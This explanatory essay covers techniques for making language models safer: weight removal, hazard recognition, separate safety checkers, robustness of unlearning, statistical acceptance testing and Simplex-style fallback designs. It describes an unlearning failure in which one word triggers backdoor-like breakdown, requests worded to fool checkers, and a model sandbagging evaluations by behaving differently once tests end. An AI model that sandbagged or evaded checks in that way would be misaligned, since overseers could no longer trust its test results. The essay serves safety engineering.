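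To refuse well, a model has to understand a request, see what it could lead to and keep to its decision when the user asks again. Reducing the model can damage any of these abilities. If Bowman had stopped halfway through disconnecting HAL, he might have faced a less able computer that still had the same conflicting orders.

Removing weights from a model can improve its dispositions if the removal targets those dispositions. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad advice, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Orgad and colleagues found weights that contribute to this spread and set them to zero before the fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved less on other subjects.

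### Recognising a hazard

A model may also need information about a danger to avoid it. A programming assistant trained without any text about hacking might write code that puts whatever a customer types straight into a database command, because it has not learned that someone could type a command instead of a name.

The evidence on toxic language supports this argument. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 1B, a small model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. This model wrote the least toxic text of all the versions tested, but was the worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. It got better at telling them apart after training on toxic sentences from Reddit, but not after training on harmless ones.

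The team then tried to keep the benefit without teaching the model to write such text. The model read toxic sentences in full, but its training either skipped the loss on the toxic words or penalised the model for predicting them. It still had to predict the harmless words that followed, so training still encouraged it to understand what came before. Both versions recognised toxicity better than a model with ordinary training on the same text, and wrote less of it. The researchers measured recognition by training a small classifier on each model's activations, which shows that the information was there but not that the model would act on it.

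In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, so the model still learns what such requests look like.

But a model can learn to refuse a whole subject with very little knowledge of it, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did with medicine. The hospital's model needs to recognize when two medicines are dangerous together, which takes much more knowledge than recognizing that a question is about medicine.

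A developer can instead give the knowledge to a separate checker, which reads each request and each draft answer. If the checker can output only "safe" or "unsafe", a user can't get instructions for making a pathogen from it, however much information about pathogens it contains. The main model then doesn't need that knowledge.

The checker will make mistakes, though. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a checker for sorting web pages that caught 81% of toxic pages, and 88% of the pages it flagged were toxic. If a model refused 90% of harmful requests and an equally good checker caught 81% of the ones it didn't refuse, 1.9% of harmful requests would get through (0.10 × 0.19). That assumes the two make mistakes independently, but a cleverly worded request might fool both.

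Like any filter, a checker also gives no protection when users run a published model without it. And although it can reject a dangerous database command, the programming assistant may be unable to write a safe one.

Orgad and colleagues' results suggest a third option, a model that understands harm but can't easily produce harmful content. Their treated models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, although they sometimes refused until the researchers started the answer for them. The protection wouldn't stop someone who had the weights, because training on harmful examples largely restored the removed ability.

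### Coping with unusual cases

A model can pass every test of its usual work and still fail because of one unexpected word. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. This term is common in the WMDP forget texts. The right answer was still listed, and a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most of the questions, so the change should have made them easier, if anything.

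Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two related methods, and by 43.3% for six versions of NPO and similar methods. The largest drop was 58.4%, which would take a model's score from 58% to about 24%, no better than guessing. Yet the same models had mostly kept their scores on the unchanged questions.

The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RMU trains the network to produce noise in response to forget text, and a word from that text can trigger the noise even in a harmless question. Pushing the activations further towards the random target made the problem worse, so more thorough unlearning can make a model more fragile.

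Adding a little random noise to the retain examples' activations during unlearning recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy for RMU and related methods, and half for the other methods. The noise didn't noticeably weaken the forgetting.

This kind of failure could be common at the hospital, because patients often mention COVID, even when they only want to move an appointment.

### An acceptance test

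Before using the model, the hospital could run an acceptance test. Suppose it asks 3,000 questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^3000. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, set this to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

So the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If n trials produce no failures, this upper bound is about 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million cases would take about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

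A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. With 10,000 questions a day, it would mean ten failures a day.

Trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 questions are 100 questions worded 30 ways each, they may give little more information than 100 trials, for which the bound is about 3%. The Riverside team's smallest test set had 100 prompts but only ten requests, each paired with ten pictures.

Above all, the bound only applies to cases like those in the test. Suppose the hospital's staff write all 3,000 questions and none mentions a virus, while 1% of real messages do. If the model fails on 40% of those messages, they alone add 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate, four times the bound. Drawing the test questions at random from real messages would almost certainly reveal these failures. It would probably miss much rarer cases, because 3,000 random messages have a 74% chance of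 not including something that occurs once in 10,000.

The hospital should therefore test unusual cases separately. If w is the share of real messages in each group and u is the upper bound for that group, then

overall failure rate ≤ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

For example, 3,000 ordinary questions and 300 that mention a virus, with no failures in either group, give bounds of 0.1% and 1%. If 1% of messages mention a virus, the overall bound is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.11%. (Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.)

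The hospital also has to decide what counts as a failure. A wrong answer, an invented answer, a needless refusal and help with a dangerous request are different failures, and finding each may take different questions. The hospital has to test again after any change to the weights, the system prompt or the tools. These tests don't help if the model is sandbagging, because it may behave differently once they are over.

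### Planning for reduced operation

Engineers in other fields often design systems to continue with less ability, or to stop, when something goes wrong. In automated driving, they design a car to reach a minimal risk condition when it can't safely finish its trip. This usually means stopping, preferably at the side of the road.

If the car can no longer detect its surroundings properly, stopping is safer than driving on as long as it has somewhere safe to stop, but not if it's on a railway crossing. The hospital's model could similarly stop answering and pass the patient to a nurse. That works well if a nurse is available, but a patient who has just taken an overdose can't wait until morning for one.

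The Simplex architecture keeps the system running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to Sha (2001) and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the complex controller's actions without having to verify it fully.

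The monitor has to switch while the backup can still save the situation. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the monitor checks twice a second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup while an obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. If it switched at 30 metres, the backup could not prevent a crash.

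Switching too early is also a problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions a version in which the safe controller sends information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches. The monitor can also hand control back once the system has recovered, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes. *GURU* notes that identical copies of a program share the same faults, so the backup should have a different design. By that rule, a slightly pruned copy of a language model would be a poor backup for the original.

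Simplex suits an AI system best when the essential part of the task is simple and can be checked. For the online shop that charged customers twice, the backup could be a short program that allows one payment per order and holds anything else for a person to review. Nobody has a similarly simple program for answering patients' questions.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that when a request triggers Claude Opus 5's safety classifiers, Anthropic's apps automatically pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The classifiers block requests to build exploits, carry out penetration tests or look for flaws in compiled programs. Organisations in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can get a version with fewer restrictions.

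This resembles Simplex, with the classifiers as the monitor, but Opus 4.8 is also a large language model, and nobody has proved it safe. It is much worse at building exploits, so it is the safer choice when a user wants an attack that only the stronger model could build. But as a weaker model, it may well make more mistakes in ordinary work. Falling back to it also does nothing about requests that the classifiers miss, and Opus 4.8 needs its own safeguards for the attacks it can help with.

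| Design | Safer than continuing at full capability when | May be worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk condition | Stopping is safe and the system can still reach a safe stop | People depend on it at that moment |
| Simplex | A simple backup can keep the system safe, and the switch comes in time | The monitor is late, or both controllers share a fault |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The danger comes from what only the stronger model can do | The danger comes from mistakes, or the classifier misses the request |

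False alarms matter for all three designs. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, C the cost of carrying on when it is, and F the cost of falling back. Falling back is better when qC > F, or q > F/C. If holding a batch of payments costs the shop £50 and charging everyone twice costs £2,000, the shop should hold the batch whenever the alarm has more than a 2.5% chance of being real. The calculation assumes that falling back prevents the harm.

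To find out whether a fallback model can be trusted, a developer has to test it on the cases that trigger the fallback. When Opus 4.8 acts as a fallback, it receives only requests that a classifier has flagged, so a good record on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how it will handle flagged ones.
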